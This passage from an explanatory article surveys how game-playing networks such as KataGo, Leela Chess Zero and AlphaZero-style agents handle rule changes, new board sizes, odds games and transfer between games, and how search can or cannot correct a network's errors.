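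By these proportions, only about 1% of the run's 4.2 million games were on 9×9 boards, but that is still roughly 40,000 games.

Later training covered a wider range of settings. Elom0 suggested in *AI Training*, on a go forum, that networks should learn without any komi, and Wu replied that KataGo now set its own komi. For each game, the program starts from the komi that its network currently rates as fairest, then shifts it up or down at random, occasionally by a lot. Wu added that the games alternated between Chinese and Japanese rules and used boards from 7×7 to 19×19.

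KataGo also handles handicaps differently from SAI. Its search adds a small bonus for points to the usual value of winning:

bonus = c · (2/π) · arctan((s − s₀)/b)

Here s is the final margin, s₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search, b is the width of the board, and c was 0.5 at first and later 0.4. With c at 0.5 on a 19×19 board, finishing 10 points better than predicted adds about 0.15, while turning a loss into a win adds 2. Winning still matters most, but the bonus gives a program that is 40 points behind a reason to prefer a move that recovers 10. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* credits this bonus for KataGo's popularity as an opponent in handicap games, which other AlphaZero-style programs played poorly.

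KataGo became very strong despite all this variety. On 19×19 boards with a komi of 7.5, it surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero for go, after about 1.4 years of computation on a single graphics card, compared with about 74 years for ELF. Most of the reduction in computation came from other improvements to training, but the result shows that a network can learn many versions of go and still beat a specialist at the standard one.

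KataGo's training has continued in a public run since November 2020, and by late 2026 volunteers had contributed more than 106 million training games. In August 2026, the KataGo team began moving the run to transformers, the type of network that language models use. One network still covers the whole range of rules and board sizes.

According to the notes to KataGo's opening books, positions that arise naturally seldom depend on the choice of ko or superko rule, so good play under different ko rules shows very little about how the network handles them. Komi and board size affect every game, so years of good play at different settings are better evidence that the network can handle those changes. However, training on a range of rules does not make a network reliable everywhere within that range. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes specially trained opponents that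 beat KataGo under its normal rules.

### Boards larger than any in training

KataGo's design allows it to play on boards larger than 19×19, and special builds accept sizes up to 50×50. A developer who posts as Friday9i spent more than a year training a network for such boards on three graphics cards, starting from the standard KataGo network. About 85% of the training data came from KataGo's ordinary games and the rest from games on large boards.

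Friday9i (2025) then compared the two networks in matches of about 400 games, with 1,000 visits per move (*Game programs for boards more than 19x19*).

| Board | Lead of the large-board network, in Elo | Friday9i's view of the standard network |
|---|---|---|
| 19×19 | About 25 | Within its training range |
| 25×25 | About 200 | Strong |
| 29×29 | About 600 | Occasional errors, such as passing too early |
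| 30×30 to 40×40 | Large, but no figure given | Frequent errors |

On the 29×29 board, the standard network won only 9 of 405 games against the network with extra training on large boards. The two were almost equal on 19×19, so most of the gap on larger boards must come from experience with those boards. Friday9i still rated the standard network's play at 25×25 as strong, despite its losses to the specialist. Its ability seems to decline gradually over the first few sizes beyond its training range and then collapse. The official networks "start to behave nonsensically" on boards with sides in the 30s, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*.

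Friday9i was surprised to find that the standard network played quite well on a 7×50 board. That board has 350 points, fewer than the 361 on a 19×19 board, so the number of points may matter more than the length of a side.

Two other networks trained on a narrower range of boards. One, from a short test run in 2020, trained on rectangular boards up to 15×15 and never saw a 19×19 board. Its developers expected it to be weak on 19×19 for a program but perhaps still very strong by amateur standards, though they published no games to confirm this. The other was a standard KataGo network that then trained for several months only on 9×9 positions. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* reports that it is much stronger on 9×9 than the main networks, but the developers warn that it "will have forgotten how to evaluate other sizes accurately". To stay accurate on many board sizes, a network evidently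 has to keep training on all of them.

### KataGomo and games outside go

Users can quickly change komi and board size because Wu planned for those changes, but a programmer has to adapt KataGo to games Wu did not plan for. A developer called hzyhhzy modified KataGo's code to make KataGomo, a family of programs for other board games, including Hex and gomoku (five in a row). The KataGomo project estimates that less than 50 dollars of training is enough to match the best existing programs for almost any board game, and that for unpopular games the result will probably be thousands of Elo points stronger than its rivals.

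Some of these games closely resemble go. In NoGo, players place and capture stones as in go, but the first player to capture a stone loses. This reverses the value of nearly everything a go network has learned about capturing. According to hzyhhzy's *Recent Releases of katagomo*, the NoGo network trained on about 9 million games on 9×9 boards and half a million on 13×13 boards. That is more than twice as many games as Wu's whole 2019 run, although most were on much smaller boards.

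Another release, which has its own version of the source code, plays Animal Chess, a Chinese children's game in which animals of different ranks capture one another. More than 99% of its self-play games were drawn, and more than 60% were still drawn when one side started without its leopard, wolf and dog.

Other frameworks, like AlphaZero, used a general method to train networks that each specialized in one game. *Polygames* (Cazenave et al.) describes a program for training AlphaZero-style agents on many games. To add a game, a programmer writes a simulator for it and sets the format of the network's input and output. Polygames went on to beat top human players at Hex on a 19×19 board.

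### Leela Chess Zero and shuffled starting positions

Leela Chess Zero's developers did not originally design it to play under many rules. Users were asking for Chess960 by 2018, when *An appeal for a test cycle of training Leela using chess960* proposed a trial run with shuffled starting positions, in the hope that more varied openings would let the network keep improving for longer than it did with ordinary self-play.

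Leela Chess Zero added support for Chess960 in stages. In December 2019, version 0.23.0 added an option for Chess960 castling and support for suitable network files, but it did not yet include code for training on Chess960 games (Leela Chess Zero, *Lc0 v0.23.0 has been released*, 2019). Version 0.25 added the training code five months later (Leela Chess Zero, *Lc0 v0.25 has been released*, 2020).

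A small early test run produced a Leela Chess Zero network that supported Chess960, and in the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960* a user recommended trying it against weaker opponents. Although the engine could train on shuffled positions, the main training run of the period, T60, did so only briefly, using a set of prepared openings that included a few Chess960 positions. According to Nay Lin Tun, in *Leela doing well in chess 960 in TCEC!*, the developers dropped these openings because they brought no improvement.

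Leela Chess Zero did well at Chess960 anyway. During a Chess960 event at TCEC, a long-running online championship for chess engines, Nay Lin Tun wrote that it was the only engine that had not yet lost a game. Someone replied that Stockfish's network had no Chess960 training and played it rather badly. If both accounts are right, the event was largely a contest between networks trained on ordinary chess.

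They could manage partly because the unfamiliar part of a Chess960 game comes early. A user in the earlier thread remarked that after a certain point the positions mostly look like those of ordinary chess. A network trained on millions of ordinary middlegames can use that knowledge once the pieces are developed.

However, the event only ranks the engines against one another and does not measure how much strength each lost by leaving ordinary chess. The standings would have looked the same if every engine had dropped by 200 Elo points.

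### Playing without a queen, rook or knight

Another way to change the starting position is to remove one of the stronger player's pieces, which chess players call giving odds. This was once a common way to make a game between unequal players interesting. A program that gives odds has the same trouble as Leela Zero with a handicap. It estimates that the game is nearly lost, so its estimates give little basis for choosing one move over another.

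Leela Chess Zero's first remedy was a setting called contempt, which makes the program evaluate positions as if its opponent were the weaker player. Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) introduced a bot that used contempt to play without a knight on Lichess, a free chess site. Like the imaginary bonus points in SAI, contempt brings the evaluation of a lopsided position closer to even, which makes good moves easier to tell from bad ones. Ordinary networks could then play with a piece missing without further training. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reported that one of these networks coped well with several other handicaps, and in February 2024 the team added a bot that plays without a rook.

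After about a year, contributors began to train networks for odds games. As Marcogio9 (2024) explains in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, they had the earlier bot, with its contempt setting, play knight-odds games against an engine that imitated strong human play, then fine-tuned an existing network on those games. A member of the project recalls in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the new networks were much stronger than an ordinary network with contempt. This suggests that ordinary training had left a lot of room for improvement at odds games, even though removing a knight doesn't change how the pieces move.

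The bots have since played many masters. The table shows some of the results, with each player's time given as minutes for the game plus seconds added per move.

| Posted | Leela Chess Zero gives | Opponents | Time | Its wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 + 10 | 14, 2, 2 |
| January 2025 | A knight | Grandmaster Liang | 3 + 2 | 6, 4, 0 |
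| December 2025 | A rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 + 2 | 39, 11, 9 |
| December 2025 | A rook | 17 club players and masters | 90 + 30 | 18, 8, 5 |

The time control makes a large difference. Liang also played four games outside the 3 + 2 section, winning one and drawing three. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) concludes that even strong players need longer games to stay competitive at knight odds.

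The slow rook-odds games took place in Jerusalem in November 2025, with prize money to keep the players serious. Leela Chess Zero moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one home computer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) puts the engine's performance at a rating of 2,321, about the level of a FIDE Master, two titles below grandmaster. The same bot performed at 2,909 in blitz against the top-50 grandmasters. Lichess's automatic analysis gave each of the five people who won in Jerusalem an accuracy of at least 97%.

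The network behind the rook-odds bot was a year old by then, and nobody had trained a better one for rook odds. It also covers games without a knight, games without a bishop, and Chess960 games without a knight. Most of the recent gains had come from changes to the search. The results therefore measure the whole system and do not separate what the network learned about odds from the effects of the search and the contempt setting.

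One bot plays at odds its network was not trained for. It gives up its queen for one of the opponent's knights, but it has no network of its own and uses one trained for rook odds. In early 2026 Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost against it over 30 consecutive games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then gave the players an extra second per move, and after several days Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14. No other grandmaster came close to an even score at that speed.

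So a network can be very effective at odds it did not train for. Kaufman thought that a dedicated network still helps, and compared this bot with one that has its own network and gives up two knights. He rated two knights as a slightly larger handicap, but that bot had done almost as well against people. The comparison is rough because the handicaps and the opponents both differed.

Winning odds games against people is also a different skill from playing well. The Lichess article *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Choosing at random is safe against anyone, but a player who spots an opponent's habits can win more by exploiting them. The odds bots look for moves that people answer badly, which may not be the best moves against perfect play. Their record is better evidence of how well an engine can adapt to a lost position and a human opponent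 than of how well it would find the best move in an unfamiliar game.

### Engines for many chess variants

Some engines cover chess variants with much larger rule changes. MultiAra, which Johannes Czech announced in *CrazyAra, ClassicAra, MultiAra 0.9.5 release*, plays all eight variants on Lichess. These include crazyhouse, in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, and antichess, in which players try to lose all their pieces. Its networks first learned from games people played on Lichess between 2013 and 2020. Self-play then improved them on every variant except Chess960.

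Starting from human games differs from AlphaZero's approach, because those games already contain a good deal of knowledge about each variant. It also requires variants that people have played for years, since a newly invented one has no collection of human games.

Fairy-Stockfish, a relative of Stockfish, relies less on training. A user can describe a new variant in a settings file, and the program can play it immediately using a general, handwritten evaluation formula. This formula is cruder than a good neural network, but to use a network as well, the program needs one trained for that variant.

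Both programs are fairly general systems. KataGo comes closer to a general network, although every game it plays is a form of go.

### The comparisons that are missing

In his 2019 paper, Wu tested six parts of KataGo's design by training shorter runs without them, but he did not test the variety of rules this way. He wrote that varying the rules and openings "very likely" had only a limited effect on strength, and that its main purpose was to make the program more useful to amateurs who want their games analysed. He was probably right, but no experiment measured the effect on strength.

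A direct test would be to train two networks with the same design and the same amount of computation, one only on 19×19 boards with a komi of 7.5 and the other on the full range of settings. The two could then play each other under the standard rules and at other settings, to measure where the varied training makes a network weaker or stronger. The most informative matches would use a rule that neither network had trained on, such as a board with two corners missing, because they would show whether practice with many rules helps a network cope with an unanticipated one.

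Friday9i's matches come closest to this, comparing a standard network with one that had extra training on the boards in question. They support the fairly narrow conclusion that KataGo's flexibility extends only slightly beyond the board sizes it trained on. No equivalent matches have been published for chess. Leela Chess Zero's contributors say their odds networks are much stronger than the ordinary ones, but their posts include no score from a match between the two.

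## Carrying a trained network over to a changed game

Contributors to Leela Chess Zero trained its odds networks by fine-tuning an existing network, which can take much less computation than training from scratch. But starting from trained weights can also produce a weaker network than starting from random weights, an effect researchers call negative transfer.

To find out which has happened, someone has to train both networks and have them play each other. Soemers, Mella and colleagues did this in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) for 150 pairs of old and new variants, and for 96 pairs of more distant games. Their games came from Ludii, a program that contains hundreds of board games written in one description language.

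### Matching the inputs and outputs of two games

The grids in a network's input are called channels. Before copying weights to a new game, a programmer has to decide which of the new game's channels correspond to which of the old game's.

Some channels, such as the one that marks where the last move ended, are easy to match because nearly every game has them. Pieces are harder to match. The team's program first looks for a piece with the same name in the old game. If there isn't one, it compares the pieces' written rules by counting the edits needed to turn one description into the other.

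In a transfer from minishogi to full shogi, for example, the board grows from 5×5 to 9×9, and the number of piece types per player, counting promoted pieces, rises from 10 to 14. The shogi rook gets the weights of the minishogi rook. Minishogi has no lance, a piece that moves any distance straight ahead, so the lance gets a copy of the weights of the minishogi piece with the most similar rules.

For the first layer of the network, the copying works like this:

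W_new(k, j) = W_old(k, i), if channel j of the new game matches channel i of the old one

Here W(k, j) is the 3×3 filter that connects input channel j to the layer's k-th output grid. If a new channel has no match, its weights start at random for fine-tuning. For zero-shot play they are 0, so the network ignores that channel. The new network omits old channels that have no match. The middle layers carry over unchanged and, like KataGo's, work on any board size.

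The program also has to match the networks' outputs. Games such as Hex and go, in which players only place stones, need one output grid for ordinary moves. Games with moving pieces have 49, one for each combination of seven horizontal and seven vertical distances, with all distances of three or more squares grouped together. When a network is transferred from a placement game to a movement game, the program copies the single grid's weights to all 49. In the other direction, it keeps only the grid for moves that start and end on the same square. Hardly any movement game uses that grid, so almost nothing useful is transferred in the last policy layer.

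This copying would be exact if the two games were the same game described in different ways. It depends very little on what the rules do with the pieces. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* that they wrote the matching rules by hand, but only once for all of Ludii, so a new pair of games needs no extra work.

### Larger and smaller boards

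For the main experiment, the team chose nine games with two to six variants each, 39 in all. They trained one network per variant for 20 hours on 8 GPUs and 80 CPU cores. Most networks had only about 200,000 weights, so the results come from modest players, well short of AlphaZero or KataGo.

Each network then played 300 games on each of the other variants of its game against the native network, the one trained on that variant. Both sides searched with 800 simulations per move. The team then fine-tuned each transferred network on the new variant for another 20 hours and matched it against the native network again.

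Most of the variants differ in board size. Networks moved to a larger board with no further training beat the network trained on that board in 25 of 54 cases. Networks moved to a smaller board never did in 54 cases, and their best score was 48%. For example, the 9×9 Hex network won every game on the 13×13 board, while the 13×13 network won less than 1% of its games on the 9×9 board.

The networks for large boards had less practice, so these results don't establish that skill learned on a small board is more general. Every network trained for 20 hours, but on a large board each network evaluation takes longer, Ludii takes longer to apply the rules, and games last for more turns. The small-board networks therefore got through more rounds of training. In Hex, the 19×19 network was so weak that it lost every game on the smaller boards, and every game on its own board against the 9×9, 11×11 and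 13×13 networks.

*AlphaViT* (Fujita, 2025) compared networks after 1,000 training rounds each, and the small-board advantage disappeared. The networks are transformers that can take boards of different sizes as input. The table gives their Elo ratings on the larger of two boards in each game, alongside the rating of a plain Monte Carlo search that runs 400 simulations per move without a network.

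| Game | Network trained on the large board | Network trained on the small board | Plain search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect 4 | 1,846 | 1,202 | 1,516 |
| Gomoku | 1,966 | 1,553 | 1,161 |
| Othello | 2,017 | 1,482 | 1,373 |

In Connect 4, the network from the small board did worse than no network at all. Counting training by rounds probably favours the large boards somewhat, since longer games yield more positions to learn from. The two studies are still consistent. Practice on a small board can beat practice on a large one when time is short, because it takes less computation, but a network with enough practice on the large board plays better there.

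Fujita also trained one network on all three games at once. It came within about 170 Elo points of AlphaZero-style specialists on the large boards, so it counts as a general network, though only across three games. On a 6×6 Othello board, a size it had not trained on, it rated only 1,090, while a network of the same design trained only on 8×8 Othello rated 1,819. Training on two other games evidently did not prepare the network for a different board size, and may have made it worse at handling one.

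Fine-tuning helped at most board sizes. After Soemers and colleagues trained the transferred networks for 20 more hours, those moved to a larger board scored above 50% against the native network in 51 of 54 cases. Those moved to a smaller board usually roughly matched or beat the native network, but four still scored below 40%. One of these four, a Diagonal Hex network moved from 19×19 to 11×11, lost every game.

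By then, the transferred networks had trained for 40 hours in total and their opponents for 20. The comparison is fair for a developer who already has the old network and is deciding how to spend the next 20 hours. It doesn't show that a developer with no network should begin with the other variant, because the opponents might have caught up if they had also trained for 40 hours.

### Graph networks

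Starting on a small board is an old idea. Banerjee, Kuhlmann and Stone, in *Value Function Transfer for General Game Playing*, had their program generate a smaller version of each new game and look for symmetries in it. More recent work often uses graph networks, which treat a position as a set of points joined by links. The network repeatedly combines each point's numbers with those of its neighbours, using the same weights at every point, so the number of points can change.

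In *Train on Small, Play the Large*, Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv (2021) built an AlphaZero-style agent around such a network. Each square is a point linked to the squares beside it. One extra point is linked to all the others, which lets information cross the board quickly. The agent also evaluates random parts of the board separately and uses the results to adjust its priors.

The agent trained for three days on Othello boards from 5×5 to 8×8, using a single GPU. It then played on a 16×16 board against an ordinary AlphaZero-style agent that had trained on that board for about ten times as long, and scored 54%. On a 20×20 board it scored 84%. In Gomoku it won every game on both large boards, but the opponents were weak. The researchers had given them a shallow network to save computation, and reported that the 19×19 opponent played poorly against every agent it faced.

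A more informative comparison keeps the design and changes only the training board. Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv trained the same graph network for three days directly on 16×16 Othello. Against a simple opponent that follows a handwritten formula, this version scored 32%, while the version trained on small boards scored 85%. Training on small boards was a better use of the three days, which agrees with the explanation for the Hex results.

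Local patterns alone were not enough in 16×16 Othello, where a version that based its priors only on separate parts of the board scored 5% against the AlphaZero-style agent. The same version scored 55% in Gomoku on the 17×17 board. Gomoku probably depends less on the whole position because a winning row of five stones fits inside a small part of the board.

Chess is harder to fit into this scheme because a move has both a starting square and a destination. Rigaux and Kashima (2024), in *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation*, solved this by representing each possible move as a link between two squares. Their network, AlphaGateau, receives information about each link and returns a prior for each one. The information includes whether the move is legal and which kinds of piece could make it. A larger board only adds squares and links.

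They trained AlphaGateau on 5×5 chess for 100 rounds and tested it on the normal board as it learned. These are its ratings on 8×8 chess, on a scale that the team built from games among its own agents:

| Stage | Rating on 8×8 chess |
|---|---|
| After 5×5 training only | 807 |
| After a couple of rounds of fine-tuning | 1,181 |
| After 100 rounds of fine-tuning | 1,876 |

The 5×5 training was useful, and fine-tuning quickly improved on it. But a smaller AlphaGateau network that trained on 8×8 chess from the start did about as well with roughly the same number of rounds and the same GPU time. The 5×5 training took a further two days and brought no clear gain in final strength. This comparison is rough, because the team trained each network only once and their early tests suggest that the larger network might have become stronger than the smaller one with more games.

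A network can carry a piece's old value over to a new game. In one game played before any fine-tuning, the 5×5 network played White on a full-size board and seemed to undervalue a knight. Rigaux and Kashima think the likely reason is that a knight has less room on a 5×5 board and is harder to use well there. Tomašev and colleagues had already found that a knight's value changes with the rules.

### New shapes and new goals

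Changes other than board size hurt untuned networks far more. Breakthrough, a race between two sets of pawns, can be played on a square or a hexagonal board. In all 18 transfers between the two shapes, the network scored under 3% without further training. After fine-tuning, scores ranged from 41% to 95%.

Hex gives a cleaner test of a changed goal. Two players take turns putting stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two opposite sides wins. In misère Hex, the player who makes that connection loses. The board, stones and legal moves are the same, so every channel has a perfect match. Diagonal Hex keeps the original goal, but two cells count as connected only if a single edge runs from a corner of one to a corner of the other.

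The table shows how some of the transferred networks of Soemers and colleagues scored against the native ones.

| Old game | New game | With no further training | After 20 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 11×11 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 98% |
| Misère Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 45% |
| Diagonal Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 6% |
| Gomoku, 9×9 | Connect6, 19×19 | 37% | 95% |
| Minishogi, 5×5 | Shogi, 9×9 | 97% | 87% |

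Misère Hex inverts the goal of Hex, so a network trained on Hex has backwards value estimates and priors that favour losing moves. The search followed the new rules, but 800 simulations per move could not make up for these errors. After fine-tuning, however, the 11×11 Hex network almost always beat the network trained on misère Hex from the start.

In another experiment, the team replaced the last layers that lead to the priors and the value estimate with random weights before fine-tuning. The 11×11 Hex network still reached 93% at misère Hex, so the knowledge that carried over was probably in the earlier layers. These may have learned to recognise how stones connect, which helps a player make connections in Hex and avoid them in misère Hex.

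The starting network also has to be good. The 19×19 Hex network scored only 3% at misère Hex after fine-tuning, and less than 1% when the team reset its last layers. This is clear negative transfer, even though the 11×11 network had transferred well under the same rule change.

Diagonal Hex caused the most trouble. None of the five Diagonal Hex networks fine-tuned on 11×11 Hex scored above 29%. The team suggests that the game's connection rule may be too different from Hex's. They also point out that ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex, which could make the value network less accurate.

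Those scores are uncertain. The team repeated the fine-tuning after adjusting the width of the transferred networks to match the native ones. Networks for Hex and Diagonal Hex already have the same width, so for these games the second run should have simply repeated the first. Yet the 11×11 score rose from 6% to 42%, and the score of the network from the 7×7 board rose from 15% to 56%. Luck in training can evidently shift a result by tens of percentage points. Some of the negative transfer appeared in both runs, with the networks from the two largest Diagonal Hex boards losing every game on 13×13 Hex each time.

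The minishogi network's 97% at shogi is the most striking zero-shot result between different games, where most scores were close to 0. However, a network trained on Hasami Shogi, which has one type of piece and a different way of capturing, scored 53% at shogi with no further training. That network had learned next to nothing about shogi, so the native shogi network must have been very weak. Shogi had by far the largest network in the experiment, with 3.2 million weights, and 20 hours was probably too little to train it. The minishogi network had learned enough to beat a poor shogi player, but there is no sign that it played shogi well.

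Across 150 combinations of variants, only 8 of the fine-tuned networks scored below 40%. Fine-tuning is a sensible first attempt for a developer who already has a decent network for a similar game, though it's worth also training a fresh network to check for negative transfer.

### Surgery on a Dota 2 agent

All of these networks were small, and each changed games only once. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, was far larger and went through changes for months. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and the publisher regularly releases patches that alter the rules, for example by changing what a character can do. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2019) reports that training took ten months on thousands of GPUs, so restarting after every patch would have been very expensive.

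The developers instead altered the trained network to fit the new version and continued training, a process they called surgery. They tried to make the altered network play just as it had before, so that it lost no skill in the change. Some surgeries dealt with patches, and others enlarged the network or gave it new information about the game. The developers performed about one every two weeks, or roughly 20 over the ten months.

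In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat Team OG, the Dota 2 world champions. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. These results show that a network can become superhuman while its game keeps changing, provided it trains on each new version. Surgery gave the developers a strong agent to work with throughout the project, but Rerun, a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch on the final version of the game, became stronger than OpenAI Five.

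## Changing the game without any retraining

OpenAI kept training its Dota 2 agent after every patch, but a developer may have only a finished network and a new set of rules. When a program uses the old network without retraining it (zero-shot), how well it plays depends on how many of the network's errors its search can correct in the time it has.

### Finding a move that used to be bad

Suppose a rule change has made an unlikely move very strong. The familiar move has a prior of 0.40 and an average value of 0.10. The new move has a prior of only 0.001, because it was nearly always a mistake under the old rules, and its value is set to 0 until the search tries it. C is 1.5, about what AlphaZero's formula gives after 5,000 visits.

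If all N simulations so far have gone to the familiar move, the two scores are roughly:

familiar move = 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.40 / √N

new move = 0 + 1.5 × 0.001 × √N

After 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used for each move in training, the familiar move scores 0.12 and the new one 0.04. The search first tries the new move at about 5,200 simulations, when the two scores meet. If the new move's prior had been 0.003, the search would have tried it within the first 800.

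The program plays the move with the most visits, so simulating the new move once is not enough for it to be played. Suppose the value network correctly rates the position after the new move at 0.50. Nearly every later simulation then goes to the new move, but it still needs more visits than the familiar move's 5,200, which takes about 10,400 simulations in total.

In a match, AlphaZero gets through that many in under a fifth of a second. The delay matters more in positions several moves ahead, which may get only a few hundred visits, so the search will often not try a strong new move there. A plan that needs two such moves in a row is even harder to find, because the search has to discover the second one in a position it has hardly visited.

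The search tries a new move much sooner when the rule change makes the familiar move bad than when the familiar move still works but the new one is better. If the familiar move's average value drops to −0.10, the search first visits the new move after about 30 simulations, provided it doesn't switch to some other move first.

These figures also depend on the value a program gives to untried moves. *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) lists several choices, including 0, the average value of the moves already tried, and the highest average among those moves. The program in *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) starts untried moves at −1, a loss. Its developers thought AlphaZero's published value of 0 was on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 also means a loss. They found that counting untried moves as draws often made the search explore too widely, especially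 in bad positions.

With C fixed at 1.5, the choice changes the example as follows:

| Value of an untried move | Simulations before the new move's first visit |
|---|---|
| 0.10, the average of the tried moves | About 400 |
| 0, a draw | About 5,200 |
| −1, a loss | About 540,000 |

AlphaZero's rising C would reduce the last figure to about 120,000. A developer can change this setting without training, but a high value also sends simulations to every bad move, which makes the search shallower.

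Search can correct a network's priors very well when conditions are good. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero on 8,648 ordinary chess puzzles. In each puzzle, the correct move was the top choice at some intermediate layer of the policy network but not in its final output. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, while the network's final choice was usually a quiet move. When they ran the search that Leela Chess Zero uses in training, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average.

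This was possible because the correct moves had an average prior of about 17%, far above the 0.1% in the example, and the value network gave the positions after them an average winning chance of 75.6%. Sandmann and colleagues point out that the search would otherwise have abandoned the move. After a rule change, the prior may be much lower and the value estimate may be wrong too.

### When the value estimates are wrong

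Suppose the value network in the worked example underrates the new move, scoring the resulting position at 0. The first visit then provides no evidence that the move is good, and it halves the move's bonus. With C still at 1.5, the second visit comes only after about 19,000 simulations, or about 14,000 with AlphaZero's rising C.

Silver and colleagues argued that AlphaZero's search copes well with the network's errors because it averages many estimates, so the errors tend to cancel. This works for errors that point in different directions:

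average estimate = average true value + shared error + average of the random errors

As the search adds positions, the average of the random errors shrinks towards zero, but the shared error stays the same. A rule change can easily cause shared errors. For example, if stalemate becomes a win, the old network will undervalue many endgames, and averaging their values will not remove the error. The search gets a correct value only when a simulation reaches the end of the game and the simulator scores it.

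Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested how far search can make up for such errors. They trained MuZero agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man, and tested them on new mazes. When MuZero searched with its own learned model of the game, as it normally does, more search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but scores dropped sharply beyond that.

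The team also had the agents search with the game's real simulator instead of the learned model, which removed model errors from the search. Search then helped more, particularly for agents that had trained on few mazes. But scores levelled off well below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes, and had begun to fall by 3,125 simulations. Since the simulator was accurate, the remaining errors must have come from the priors and value estimates.

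Making the search try every move doesn't solve the problem either. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the usual search with a breadth-first one, which examines all moves equally and relies only on the value estimates. The agents' performance collapsed, even in the environments they had trained on. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, they did much worse than if they had followed the policy network alone. The team's explanation is that value estimates tend to be least accurate after moves that the policy network considers unlikely. These often include moves that a rule change has just made strong, so the value estimate for such a move may be wrong even when the search examines it.

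### Mazes whose gaps move

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) asked whether a different kind of search could recover from these errors more quickly. Their agent crosses an 8×8 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, passing through two horizontal walls with one gap each. In one training maze, the first gap is on the left and the second is on the right. The other training maze reverses this order. After training an agent on one maze, they moved the gaps and tested the agent without retraining it.

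The network's only input is the agent's position, so its priors and values remain those of the old maze. Only the simulator contains the new walls. This is a severe test, since a chess network at least receives the current position of every piece.

The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal, multiplied by 0.95 for every step taken. The shortest possible route on an empty grid takes 14 steps, which earns about 0.49. An agent that has not arrived after 100 steps earns nothing.

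The standard search wastes much of its budget at closed gaps. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, with no penalty, and the network still gives the square in front of the old gap a high value. The search therefore keeps simulating the same bump. Each bump lowers the estimate by only 5%, so halving the estimate takes 14 bumps in a row.

Raising C might seem the obvious remedy, but the extra exploration still follows the old priors. Removing the priors helped in some mazes, though the agent remained far behind what a better search achieved. Tamassia and Böhmer made three changes to the standard search:

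- **Greedy search.** They set C to 0, so the search follows the highest value estimates. This builds a deeper tree, which can get past the misleading squares sooner.
- **Reusing the tree.** After each step, the program keeps the part of the tree that starts from the agent's new position. If several branches match, it keeps the deepest.
- **Blocking loops.** If a move leads back to a position already on the same path, the program removes that move from the tree. The search can then simulate a bump into a wall only once before it has to try something else.

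Ten networks were trained for each training maze, and the results were averaged over ten test runs per network. The new search outperformed the standard one in all the changed mazes, most of all when both gaps had switched sides. In that maze, the standard search barely improved even with a fairly large search budget, while the new search solved it with a small one.

Blocking loops mattered most, and scores fell to nearly zero at every budget without it. In a separate check with a tree of 512 positions, the search never got past the wall when loops weren't blocked. Starting a new tree at every step or raising C to 1 hurt mainly when the budget was small.

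It is unclear how much of this would carry over to chess or go. The maze search tries all four moves from a position before going deeper, so it soon tries even moves with a low prior. Doing the same in chess, with about 30 legal moves in a typical position, would take much more computation. Blocking loops would add little in go under superko, which already forbids repeated positions. Greedy search is also riskier against an opponent, because the old network may undervalue the best reply. Still, the study shows that the design of the search can matter as much as the number of simulations.

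### Brick Tic-Tac-Toe

Tan and Motani (2022), in *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, ran a similar test on a two-player game. Each player tries to get four in a row on a 7×7 board, where a brick blocks one square. A full board counts as a win for the second player, but the first player can force a win wherever the brick is.

The researchers trained an AlphaZero-style agent for two weeks with the brick in the centre, using 100 simulations per move. Playing first, it won all 100 games against a strong program with handwritten evaluation rules, even without search. When the researchers moved the brick one square diagonally, the agent lost all 100 games, and it lost all 100 again with 1,000 simulations per move.

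The new position was no harder, as Tan and Motani show that the same sequence of moves wins with the brick in the centre or in its new place. A plain Monte Carlo search with no network won 9 of 100 games there with 1,000 simulations per move, and 51 with 10,000. With the same number of simulations, the search therefore did better without the trained network than with it.

That single position was unlucky for the agent. Tan and Motani also tested all 49 brick positions, with ten games for each, and trained two more agents, one on two positions and one on three. The table shows how often each agent won when it moved first.

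| Brick positions in training | 100 simulations per move | 1,000 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| Two | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| Three | 90.4% | 98.6% |

Ten times as much search helped a lot on average, but it raised the time per move from 6 seconds to 55. Adding two training positions helped more and took no extra time during play. The network always had an input grid that marked the brick, but with only one training position that grid never changed, so the network could not learn what a brick does. KataGo's training likewise varies the komi so that its network can learn the komi's effect.

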